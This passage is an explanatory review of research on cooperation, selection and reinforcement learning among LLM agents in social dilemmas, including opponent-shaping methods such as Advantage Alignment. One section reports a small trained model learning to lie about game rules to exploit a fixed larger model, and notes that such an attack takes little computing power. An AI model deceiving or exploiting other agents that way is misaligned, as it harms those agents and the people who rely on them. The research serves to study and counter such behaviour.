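Claude's strategies became much more elaborate. A first-generation agent opened with "a moderate donation of 40% in the first round" and then gave the average of the three donations it could see, within limits. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62% and then gave "a weighted average (76% on A's donation, 19% on B's, 5% on C's)" plus 19 points. A is the current recipient, B is the agent A last gave to, and C is the agent B gave to before that. If all three had given 80%, A would receive the maximum of 89% of the donor's holdings. If A had given nothing, it would receive 25%. In GPT-4o's published examples from the same two generations, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

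Some of the added detail had no effect. For example, the late Claude strategy included raising donations in "the final 14% of rounds", which an agent can't identify without knowing how long the game is.

Claude's late strategy also lacks a feature that theorists consider essential to stable indirect reciprocity. An agent that refuses to help a free-rider should keep its good reputation, or nobody will want to punish free-riders. But Claude's strategy gives less to an agent that gave little to a free-rider than to one that gave little to a generous agent. For example, suppose A gave B 30% and C gave 50%. The donor gives A about 60% if B had given 80%, but only 44% if B had given nothing.

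Vallinder and Hughes also ran the game with donors seeing only the recipient's last gift. Claude's improvement was then smaller, and Gemini's weak improvement disappeared. They suggest that the longer history may allow more complex norms, or that agents may simply use it to judge how generous the population is. The published strategy fits the second explanation better, because under it a donor gives more whenever anyone in the chain has given more.

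In another variant, donors could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Claude's average holdings rose somewhat and more of its runs improved, while GPT-4o's average changed little. Gemini's holdings fell sharply because its agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06%, so the punishments themselves can't explain much of its gain. The threat of punishment may have discouraged free-riding, or the difference may be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied widely both with and without punishment.

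### Selection or drift

In Claude's best run, donations rose by about 4% a generation. Selection would explain this if generous agents ended up richer and so survived more often. But every newcomer also rewrites the advice it receives, and if Claude makes the strategy slightly more generous each time, donations will rise no matter which agents survive.

Suppose the six survivors give 50% on average and the six newcomers write strategies that give 56%. The new average is 53%. If a random half then survives and the next newcomers again give six points more than the survivors, the average reaches 56%. After nine handovers it would be 77%, without any selection.

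Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. Claude's newcomers often gave more than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o's often gave less, which is what biased rewriting would produce. The direct evidence of selection is weaker. Selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six of the ten generations in Claude's best run, about what chance would produce, and in two generations in GPT-4o's best run.

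Newcomers that rewrite strategies to be more generous could also be learning. They know that the goal is to gather as many units as possible, and they can see each survivor's score. A newcomer that sees generous strategies with high scores might conclude that generosity raises scores and write an even more generous strategy. That would be in-context adaptation, but the average could also rise because newcomers have a fixed habit of writing generous strategies, so the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

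Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a control that can separate selection from drift. They gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

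The neutral condition had no money. In each round the program removed two agents at random, and the newcomers rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen agents, following the same instruction as in the markets. Success did not affect which prompts spread, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
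| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not explain the whole 57-point rise in accuracy in the market that fined errors, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be partly chance, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. The neutral condition also replaced nearly three times as many agents per round as the market did, which gave drift more opportunity. The difference in final accuracy between the market (94%) and the neutral condition (67%) was statistically significant, so selection probably contributed.

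The evidence from the market that charged for tokens is clearer, because selection moved both measures in the opposite direction from the drift. Errors carried no penalty, but accuracy fell sharply because agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably. Their prompts came to include lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

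The comparison between this market and the donor game is limited because the market's agents never deal with one another, so they have nothing to cooperate on. They also don't know the payment rule and get no feedback, so they can't work out what earns more. A neutral version of the donor game would need to pick survivors at random and shuffle the scores that newcomers read. Neither group ran one, so we don't know how much of Claude's rising generosity came from selection.

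### Replicator dynamics

Drift through rewriting is impossible if the strategies are fixed in advance and only their shares of the population change. The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, and Tewolde and colleagues used a rule of this kind to simulate selection among models. Suppose a strategy makes up a share x of the population and earns f on average, while the whole population averages F. In the next generation its share is

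x′ = x · f/F.

A strategy that earns 10% more than average therefore increases its share by 10%.

The payoffs that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* show how this works. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in plain English, because models often miss simple patterns when they choose one move at a time. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Pal and colleagues used.

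With the most direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies averaged these points per round:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Suppose half the population is cooperative and half aggressive. Cooperative strategies earn (1.55 + 3.00)/2 = 2.275 on average, aggressive ones earn (1.81 + 2.09)/2 = 1.95, and the population averages 2.1125. The cooperative share becomes 0.5 × 2.275/2.1125, or about 53.8%. Cooperative strategies then meet each other more often, so their advantage grows.

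If only 20% are cooperative, the cooperative strategies earn 1.84 and the aggressive ones earn 1.87, so the cooperative share falls to 19.8% and keeps falling. The two types earn the same when the cooperative share is about 22%. This threshold was 25% in the earlier example of tit-for-tat players among constant defectors.

### When luck can decide

Replicator dynamics assumes a population so large that chance effects average out. Willis and colleagues instead simulated 12 agents with a Moran process. Every agent plays every other agent, drawing a new strategy of its type for each match. The program then picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and replaces a randomly chosen agent with the copy. This repeats until only one type remains.

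In a population this small, a type can take over even if another type scores higher against every opponent. When ChatGPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones scored lower than the cooperative ones against all three types of opponent. Under replicator dynamics, the aggressive strategies would disappear from any starting mix. In the Moran process, they still took over 19% of populations that began with four agents of each type, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs had no effect.

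Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models and raised the number of simulations per condition from 100 to 500. The table below shows the share of populations that became entirely aggressive, with the range across three prompt styles. "Errors" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the other option.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
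|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| *If payoffs made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

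Without errors, selection worked against aggressive strategies for every model, even when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive. This was partly because the models often wrote poor aggressive strategies. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so they earned about 1.1 points a round against cooperative strategies, which earned 3 against each other.

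With that prompt, cooperative strategies from all four newer models also earned more against aggressive opponents than aggressive strategies did, though only slightly more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a large population with just these two types, the cooperative strategies would therefore spread from any starting share, so the newer models have no threshold like the 22% one for ChatGPT-4o.

Errors removed most of this advantage. In the hardest condition, with errors and an aggressive majority, three of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt ended above 67%, all with Gemini models. (Zúñiga Bolívar reports two in the text, but the results table lists three.) With the direct prompt, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round without errors and 2.07 with them. Two players that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 despite the errors, so most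 of the loss came from retaliation. Two tit-for-tat players also retaliate against each other after an accidental defection.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but the style of prompt seems at least as important. With an aggressive majority and no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up aggressive in 12% of populations with the direct prompt and 59% when it revised its own strategies. That difference is larger than the range across the four newer models with the direct prompt, which was 12% to 36%.

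Comparisons with the 2024 models are also uncertain because each newer model turned its own strategies into code, whereas ChatGPT-4o did this for both older models. Each condition also used only one set of 75 strategies. Running 500 simulations doesn't help with either problem.

### Copying in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated selection in groups, where it is harder for a cooperative strategy to respond directly to an aggressive one than in a two-player match. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies after being told to serve either the group or themselves. A population of 512 simulated users then played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The strategies came from fixed sets, so a copy couldn't be rewritten to be more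 generous.

After 2,000 generations, the averages were as follows. Efficiency here runs from 0% for the worst possible joint result to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

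The researchers attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences in who plays with whom. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them. Groups of 64 almost never consist only of collective users.

In the public goods game, the incentives also change with group size. The organiser always doubles the contributions, so a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. A player therefore loses nearly twice as much on each unit it contributes in the larger group, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of mixing. The result also depends on how strongly payoffs influence copying, although larger groups still did worse when the researchers varied this.

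GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish users made up 65% of the final population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective-risk game. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches, the same model's aggressive strategies rarely took over when all strategies started with equal shares, unless moves could go wrong. A model's results in two-player matches are therefore a poor guide to which strategies will spread when many agents share the consequences.

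## Reinforcement learning erodes cooperation, and one method restores it

The buyer that learned to haggle over Amazon products was trained against a seller whose weights stayed fixed, but Piche and colleagues trained both players at once and rewarded each only for its own points. Cooperation collapsed in all three games. When they added one term to the training algorithm, the agents in most runs learned to cooperate with each other and to retaliate when a co-player exploited them.

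### Three games

Every match lasted ten rounds. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Pal and colleagues also used. The prompt labelled the moves A and B and never named the game.

In Split No-Comm, two agents called Alice and Bob divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their claims for one kind of item total more than 10, the program divides those items in proportion to the claims, so two claims of 10 give each agent 5.

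Suppose hats are worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If both claim everything, each gets 60 points. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls, each gets 105. But claiming more never lowers an agent's score in the current round, so this is a social dilemma. Claiming everything is equivalent to defecting, and the researchers call it greedy.

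Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. A round goes like this:

1. The program gives Alice rock and Bob scissors, and each sees only their own hand. Rock beats scissors, so each of the 10 coins on offer is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob.
2. Alice sends Bob a message, perhaps saying that she has rock, and Bob replies. Either may lie.
3. Both state how many coins they want.
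4. The program divides the coins by the same rule as before. If Alice claims 10 and Bob claims none, Alice gets 100 points and Bob gets nothing. If both claim 10, Alice gets 50 and Bob gets 5.
5. The program reveals both hands and both claims. Bob speaks first in the next round.

Bob gives up only 5 points by leaving the coins to Alice, but he depends on her to do the same when he has the higher hand. Each has the higher hand half the time on average, so two agents that always leave the coins to whichever has the higher hand average 50 points a round each, while two that always claim everything average 27.5.

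### Why both agents become greedy

The researchers used a multi-player version of GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The agents play a group of games with the same random events, such as the hands dealt. For each action, the algorithm adds up the points the agent earned from that round onwards, counting later points for less. It then subtracts the average of this total for the same round in the other games to get the action's advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

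Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the co-player cooperates with probability p, whatever the agent does. Defecting then earns 1 + p points more than cooperating, as in Qwen's single-round calculation, so training makes the agent defect more often. Training has the same effect on the co-player, so p falls. Defecting still earns more, so both end up defecting and get 1 point each.

The algorithm counts rewards from later rounds, so it would account for a co-player's retaliation during the match. But returning a co-player's cooperation increases an agent's reward only if the co-player already reciprocates, and neither agent learns to reciprocate first. Reciprocating would also make cooperation more rewarding for the co-player, whose training would then make it cooperate more. Ordinary training misses this benefit because each update treats the co-player's current strategy as fixed.

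Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, and all of them became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above 1 point a round and gradually fell to 1. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy agents before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The fixed number of rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because they found no difference when they trained with matches of random length.

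*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar loss in bargaining. When one trained model played both sides, their combined earnings were lower than before training because each side made offers the other could not profitably accept.

### Exploiting cooperators and fixed models

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' points. In Trust-and-Split, pairs trained this way averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. But when these agents played against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 points and the greedy agents earned 50.6.

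The greedy agents thus earned barely more than cooperators earn with each other, but their partners lost about two-thirds of their points. An agent that claimed all the coins whenever it had the higher hand would still average at least 25 points against a greedy co-player, so the cooperators must have claimed too little in some rounds when the coins were worth more to them. Two greedy agents earn 27.5 each, so someone whose agent often meets greedy agents would do better to make it greedy too.

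Ordinary language models have a similar weakness. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, run with low reasoning effort and fixed weights. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of the large one, and the gap between their scores kept widening. One of its tactics was lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it said that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims and used its written reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking them.

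Greedy agents trained against copies of themselves had told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The difference probably comes from the co-player. Lying helps only if the co-player acts on what it reads, and these copies claimed everything whatever they were told.

The same lie also worked on GPT-5 nano, again on low reasoning effort, although the researchers ran that test only once. Each of these training runs took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, so this kind of attack takes little computing power. Neither target was among the strongest models of 2026, and a model that reasoned for longer might notice a false statement about rock-paper-scissors. But a learner can keep trying until something works, and it will keep working because a fixed model repeats its mistakes. In price bargaining, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained took more than twice as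 much of the surplus as GPT-5.4 did with high reasoning effort.

### LOLA: anticipating the co-player's next update

Opponent shaping tries to include the benefit that ordinary training misses, the effect of an agent's behaviour on what its co-player learns. It began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented as a correction to ordinary training. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' weights, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the total points each can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead increases

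V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the change that the co-player's next update will make to its weights, and η is the size of that update. The co-player's points depend on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can influence the update by changing its own weights. To a first approximation, this adds to the ordinary update a term proportional to

(∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The left factor measures how much agent 1 gains when the co-player's weights change. The right factor measures how agent 1's weights change the direction in which the co-player learns. If agent 1 starts to return cooperation, the co-player gains more from cooperating, so its next update makes it cooperate more, which benefits agent 1.

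Foerster and colleagues tested this with very simple agents, whose whole strategy was five probabilities of cooperating. Adding 3 to each of their payoffs gives the 2, 0, 3 and 1 used by Tewolde and colleagues, and the scores here are on that scale. Two ordinary learners playing each other earned 1.02 points each per round, and two LOLA learners earned 1.94. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and the ordinary learners in 21%. When the two types met, the LOLA learner earned 1.72 and the ordinary learner 1.46, both more than ordinary learners earned against each other.

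LOLA needs the co-player's weights, which a rival is unlikely to share. An agent can estimate them from the co-player's moves, but LOLA agents cooperated less when they did this in the Coin Game, where a player loses 2 points when the co-player takes a coin of that player's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew the weights and about 60% when they estimated them.

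LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA requires too much computation for language models because its added term relates every weight of one agent to every weight of the other, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size.

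### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this with much less computation. They built on *LOQA* (2024), which does not need the co-player's weights and assumes only that the more reward an action brings the co-player, the more often the co-player chooses it.

The co-player's payoff from one of its actions depends partly on what agent 1 does next. Agent 1 can therefore encourage an action by treating the co-player well afterwards, or discourage it by treating the co-player badly. Agent 1 should encourage the actions that turned out well for itself, so the calculation depends only on how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds and how good its present action is for the co-player.

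Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the two agents' advantages in round t. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) in agent 1's training with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so recent rounds count for more. β sets the strength of the added term, and when it is zero only ordinary training remains.

This example uses invented advantages and the values Piche and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In round 2, defecting has an advantage of +0.5 for agent 1 and −2 for the co-player, and cooperating has the opposite advantages, −0.5 and +2.

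If the co-player defected in round 1, agent 1 did badly, say with an advantage of −2. The discounted sum is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The added term for defecting is 0.45 × (−2) × (−1.8) = +1.62, which raises the total advantage of defecting from 0.5 to 2.12. Training therefore reinforces agent 1's retaliation more strongly than it would without the added term.

If the co-player cooperated in round 1, agent 1's advantage was perhaps +2, and the discounted sum is +1.8. The added term for cooperating is 0.45 × 2 × 1.8 = +1.62. The total rises from −0.5 to +1.12, so training now encourages a cooperative move that it would otherwise have discouraged.

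| Co-player's last move | Agent 1's move now | Ordinary advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.62 | +1.12 |
| Cooperated | Defect | +0.5 | −1.62 | −1.12 |
| Defected | Cooperate | −0.5 | −1.62 | −2.12 |
| Defected | Defect | +0.5 | +1.62 | +2.12 |

The moves with a positive total are those of tit-for-tat. The added term only credits agent 1 for the effect of its behaviour on a co-player that pursues its own points. Nobody programmed tit-for-tat into the agents or rewarded them for fairness.

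In this example, training would favour defecting after cooperation if β, the strength of the added term, were below about 0.15. Piche and colleagues found that too large a β also causes problems. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself. They tried three values and, for each game, kept the smallest that reliably prevented greedy play.

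Duque and colleagues trained small neural networks this way, and the networks did learn something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also proved that LOQA, and LOLA under a technical condition, use the same product of advantages less directly. They further proved that the added term is zero when the agents are already in equilibrium. It therefore won't push them away from a good equilibrium, but it also won't move two agents out of permanent mutual defection, so it has to take effect before they reach that point.

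### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues made two further changes to keep training stable with language models. They estimated advantages by comparing games with the same random events, instead of using a separate network. They also stored earlier versions of the agent and had it play against one of these, rather than its current self, in half the games, so that it wouldn't learn to deal only with its own latest habits.

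With Qwen2.5 7B, the trained pairs earned 2.96 of a possible 3 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scores per round in the other two games were as follows (where two scores appear, the agent named first earned the first one):

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 | 49.9 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 27.5 |
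| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator against greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The new agents achieved less joint gain than two pure cooperators do, but greedy co-players could take very little from them. In one Trust-and-Split match, Alice claimed more after Bob had been greedy, then cooperated again two rounds later, once Bob had gone back to cooperating. The agent's weights no longer change at this stage, so it is adapting in context, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning.

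These averages combine two very different outcomes, because 2 of the 8 training runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned the greedy score, the other six averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, roughly 93% of the maximum in each game.

The failed runs may also explain some apparent exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents averaged 44.9 points against cooperators, which earned 37.1. If the two failed runs played like the other greedy agents, the remaining six scored about the same as the cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents are still ahead under the same assumption, by about 131 points to 114, so they did take some advantage of co-players that never retaliate.

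Instructions alone did not have the same effect. When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game, it succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the splitting games.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how well copies of the resulting agent did together:

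| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as co-players | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the added term was necessary in every game. In Split No-Comm, agents had to play against earlier versions to become cooperative rather than greedy, but doing so had no visible effect in Trust-and-Split. Comparing matched games mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make scores vary more. It could not matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no random events to match.

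### Training a new agent against the reciprocator

The researchers also repeated the attack they had used on GPT-OSS-120B, this time with a trained Advantage Alignment agent as the fixed target. Over eight runs, a new agent using ordinary reinforcement learning failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to cooperate if its co-player already reciprocates, because cooperating then earns more. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. The same kind of training produces greedy agents when two ordinary learners start together. If some agents in a market reciprocated, firms that trained their own agents against them purely for profit could end up with cooperative agents.

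This test is encouraging but doesn't guarantee robustness. The new agent had limited training, and a better attack might exist. The researchers acknowledge that they tested robustness only by experiment and can't put a limit on the worst case.

### How far the method reaches

So far the method has worked only on Qwen2.5. The researchers also tried Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. In all three runs, the model's output became increasingly random after about 400 steps and then malformed. Adjusting the settings might have helped, but they didn't test this. They attribute the failed Qwen runs to a numerical mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that updates the weights, which gradually damaged the model's language. That sounds like an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the idea, but anyone using the method would still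 have to check every trained agent.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce several shaping methods for a tournament between small agents. They excluded Advantage Alignment and LOQA because their own implementations of these methods failed the reproduction checks. This doesn't test the language-model version directly, but it is another reason for caution and makes an independent replication more important.

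All three of Piche's games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how to extend the formula to larger groups by adding up the terms for all the other agents. Duque and colleagues also tried a game in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if nobody leaves any nearby. Five copies of their agent, playing alongside two exploiters, scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. But that score came from the best of ten trained agents, and the agents were small networks rather than language models. Retaliation in a group also hurts bystanders, and none of these studies tested how language-model agents trained this way would deal with that.

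Training also requires the co-player's rewards, which are used to calculate its advantages, but the finished agent doesn't need either. A company can supply these rewards by training its agent against copies of the agent, as Piche and colleagues did, but it then has to guess what real co-players will want. An agent trained with the wrong rewards may punish or reward the wrong things, for example if a supplier cares more about its reputation than about the price of one order.

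Lee and colleagues avoid this requirement with DUOS, a learning rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. They trained the rule itself over many sequences of matches to maximise the agent's own points. Two small agents using DUOS eventually cooperated in 99.8% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When a DUOS agent met an ordinary learner, both cooperated about half the time at first, but after 50 matches the ordinary learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16%.

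With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, those rates give the DUOS agent about 4.4 points a round and the learner about 0.6, less than the learner would get by always defecting. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the DUOS agent using its final strategy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the DUOS agent must have induced the learner's cooperation by changing its strategy from match to match. Opponent shaping can produce reciprocity between equals, but it can also teach a less sophisticated co-player to cooperate when it would score more by defecting.

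## Training against varied and learning co-players

Advantage Alignment restores cooperation by changing the training algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary reinforcement learning and changed the co-players instead. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against programs with random strategies, and the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

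Their explanation is a chain of four claims:

1. An agent that meets many kinds of co-player, with no label to identify them, has to infer from the moves whom it is facing.
2. It therefore learns to adapt within a match and play whatever earns the most against that co-player.
3. A co-player can extort an agent that adapts, by making cooperation its best reply while keeping most of the gain.
4. When two agents can do this to each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate, and training makes both more cooperative.

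Weis and colleagues take the last two claims from *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025). That work needed two classes of agent, naive learners that updated their weights often and slower learners that observed and influenced those updates. Weis and colleagues argue that one agent can fill both roles, because it adapts in context during a match while training changes its weights between matches.

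### Extortion in numbers

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. An extortioner uses this power to keep its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of its co-player's. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, write this as

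s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P),

where s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of the extortioner and its co-player, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is a number greater than 1.

Suppose the payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in the first table. (Weis and colleagues subtracted one point from each.) Suppose also that the extortioner cooperates with probability 3/4 after its co-player cooperates, and always defects after its co-player defects. When the co-player cooperates, it earns 1 point less in that round than if it had defected. But cooperating also raises the chance that the extortioner cooperates in the next round from zero to 3/4, which adds 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 points on average. In a long match, the co-player therefore does best to cooperate every time.

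The co-player then averages 1.5 points a round and the extortioner 2.25. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.5 and 1.25, so χ, the ratio of the gains, is 2.5. If the co-player cooperates in only half the rounds, the scores fall to 1.25 and 1.625 but the ratio stays the same, so the co-player can't lower the extortioner's score without lowering its own.

Chen and Fu note that two extortioners who never change their rule both end up with the payoff for mutual defection. Sooner or later one fails to return a cooperative move, and once both have defected, neither cooperates again. The fourth claim therefore depends on learning. Each extortioner makes cooperation profitable for the other, so if both can change, each may start to return more of the other's cooperative moves. An extortioner that returned all of them would be playing tit-for-tat.

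### Small networks in a mixed pool

Each agent was a gated recurrent unit, a network that processes events one at a time and keeps a running summary of them, here in 128 numbers. Its dimensions imply fewer than 100,000 weights, while even small language models have billions. A match lasted 100 rounds, and the network could use information from all the earlier rounds.

The programs in the pool were much simpler. Each had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1.

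The agents could hardly have learned a general habit of cooperating from such programs. Against a randomly drawn one, always defecting earns about 2 points a round on average, and always cooperating earns about 1. In a long match, always cooperating does better than always defecting against only about 7% of them.

Weis and colleagues tried training with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement. In their method, the network first learns from 200,000 matches between random programs to predict moves and rewards. Before each move, it uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice slightly towards the option that scores better. The researchers then retrain the network on the matches it has played, adding 20,000 matches in each of 30 phases. A similar simulation helped language models bargain, but here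 training on the improved play also changes the network's weights.

With both methods, the learning agents converged on cooperation with each other over ten runs. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperated more as the match went on. When they recognised a program that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

### Taking the mechanism apart

When the researchers removed the programs and let the agents train only against each other, both methods ended in mutual defection. Piche and colleagues had already seen language models drift toward mutual defection when training against copies of themselves.

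In another test, the researchers kept the programs but revealed the co-player's identity at the start of each match. The agent received either the program's five probabilities or a signal that it was facing another learner. These agents also ended up defecting even though their co-players were as varied as before, so variety alone is not enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can learn a separate strategy for those matches and never has to adapt within them.

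Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to find the best response to each one within a match. When they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, earning about 1.9 points a round with Predictive Policy Improvement and 2.25 with A2C, on the scale used above. Mutual cooperation earns 2, so extortion with Predictive Policy Improvement did no better than cooperating, though it earned far more than mutual defection.

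Finally, the researchers trained two of these extortioners against each other. With Predictive Policy Improvement, both became more cooperative, within matches and over training. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defecting, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The evidence that training extortioners against each other makes them cooperate therefore comes mainly from one new algorithm in one game.

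A2C agents cooperated reliably in the full pool. Regular matches against the random programs may have kept the agents responsive to their co-players' behaviour by penalising any agent that began to cooperate with everybody, but no experiment tested this. The paper also proves that training with the new method has stable end points under certain assumptions, but not that agents cooperate at those points.

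### Would it work with language models?

VentureBeat wrongly described the trained agent as a large language model. Meulemans, who also worked on the newer paper, told the outlet that developers can reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO by varying their agents' co-players, prompts and weights, but the paper contains no experiment that tests this.

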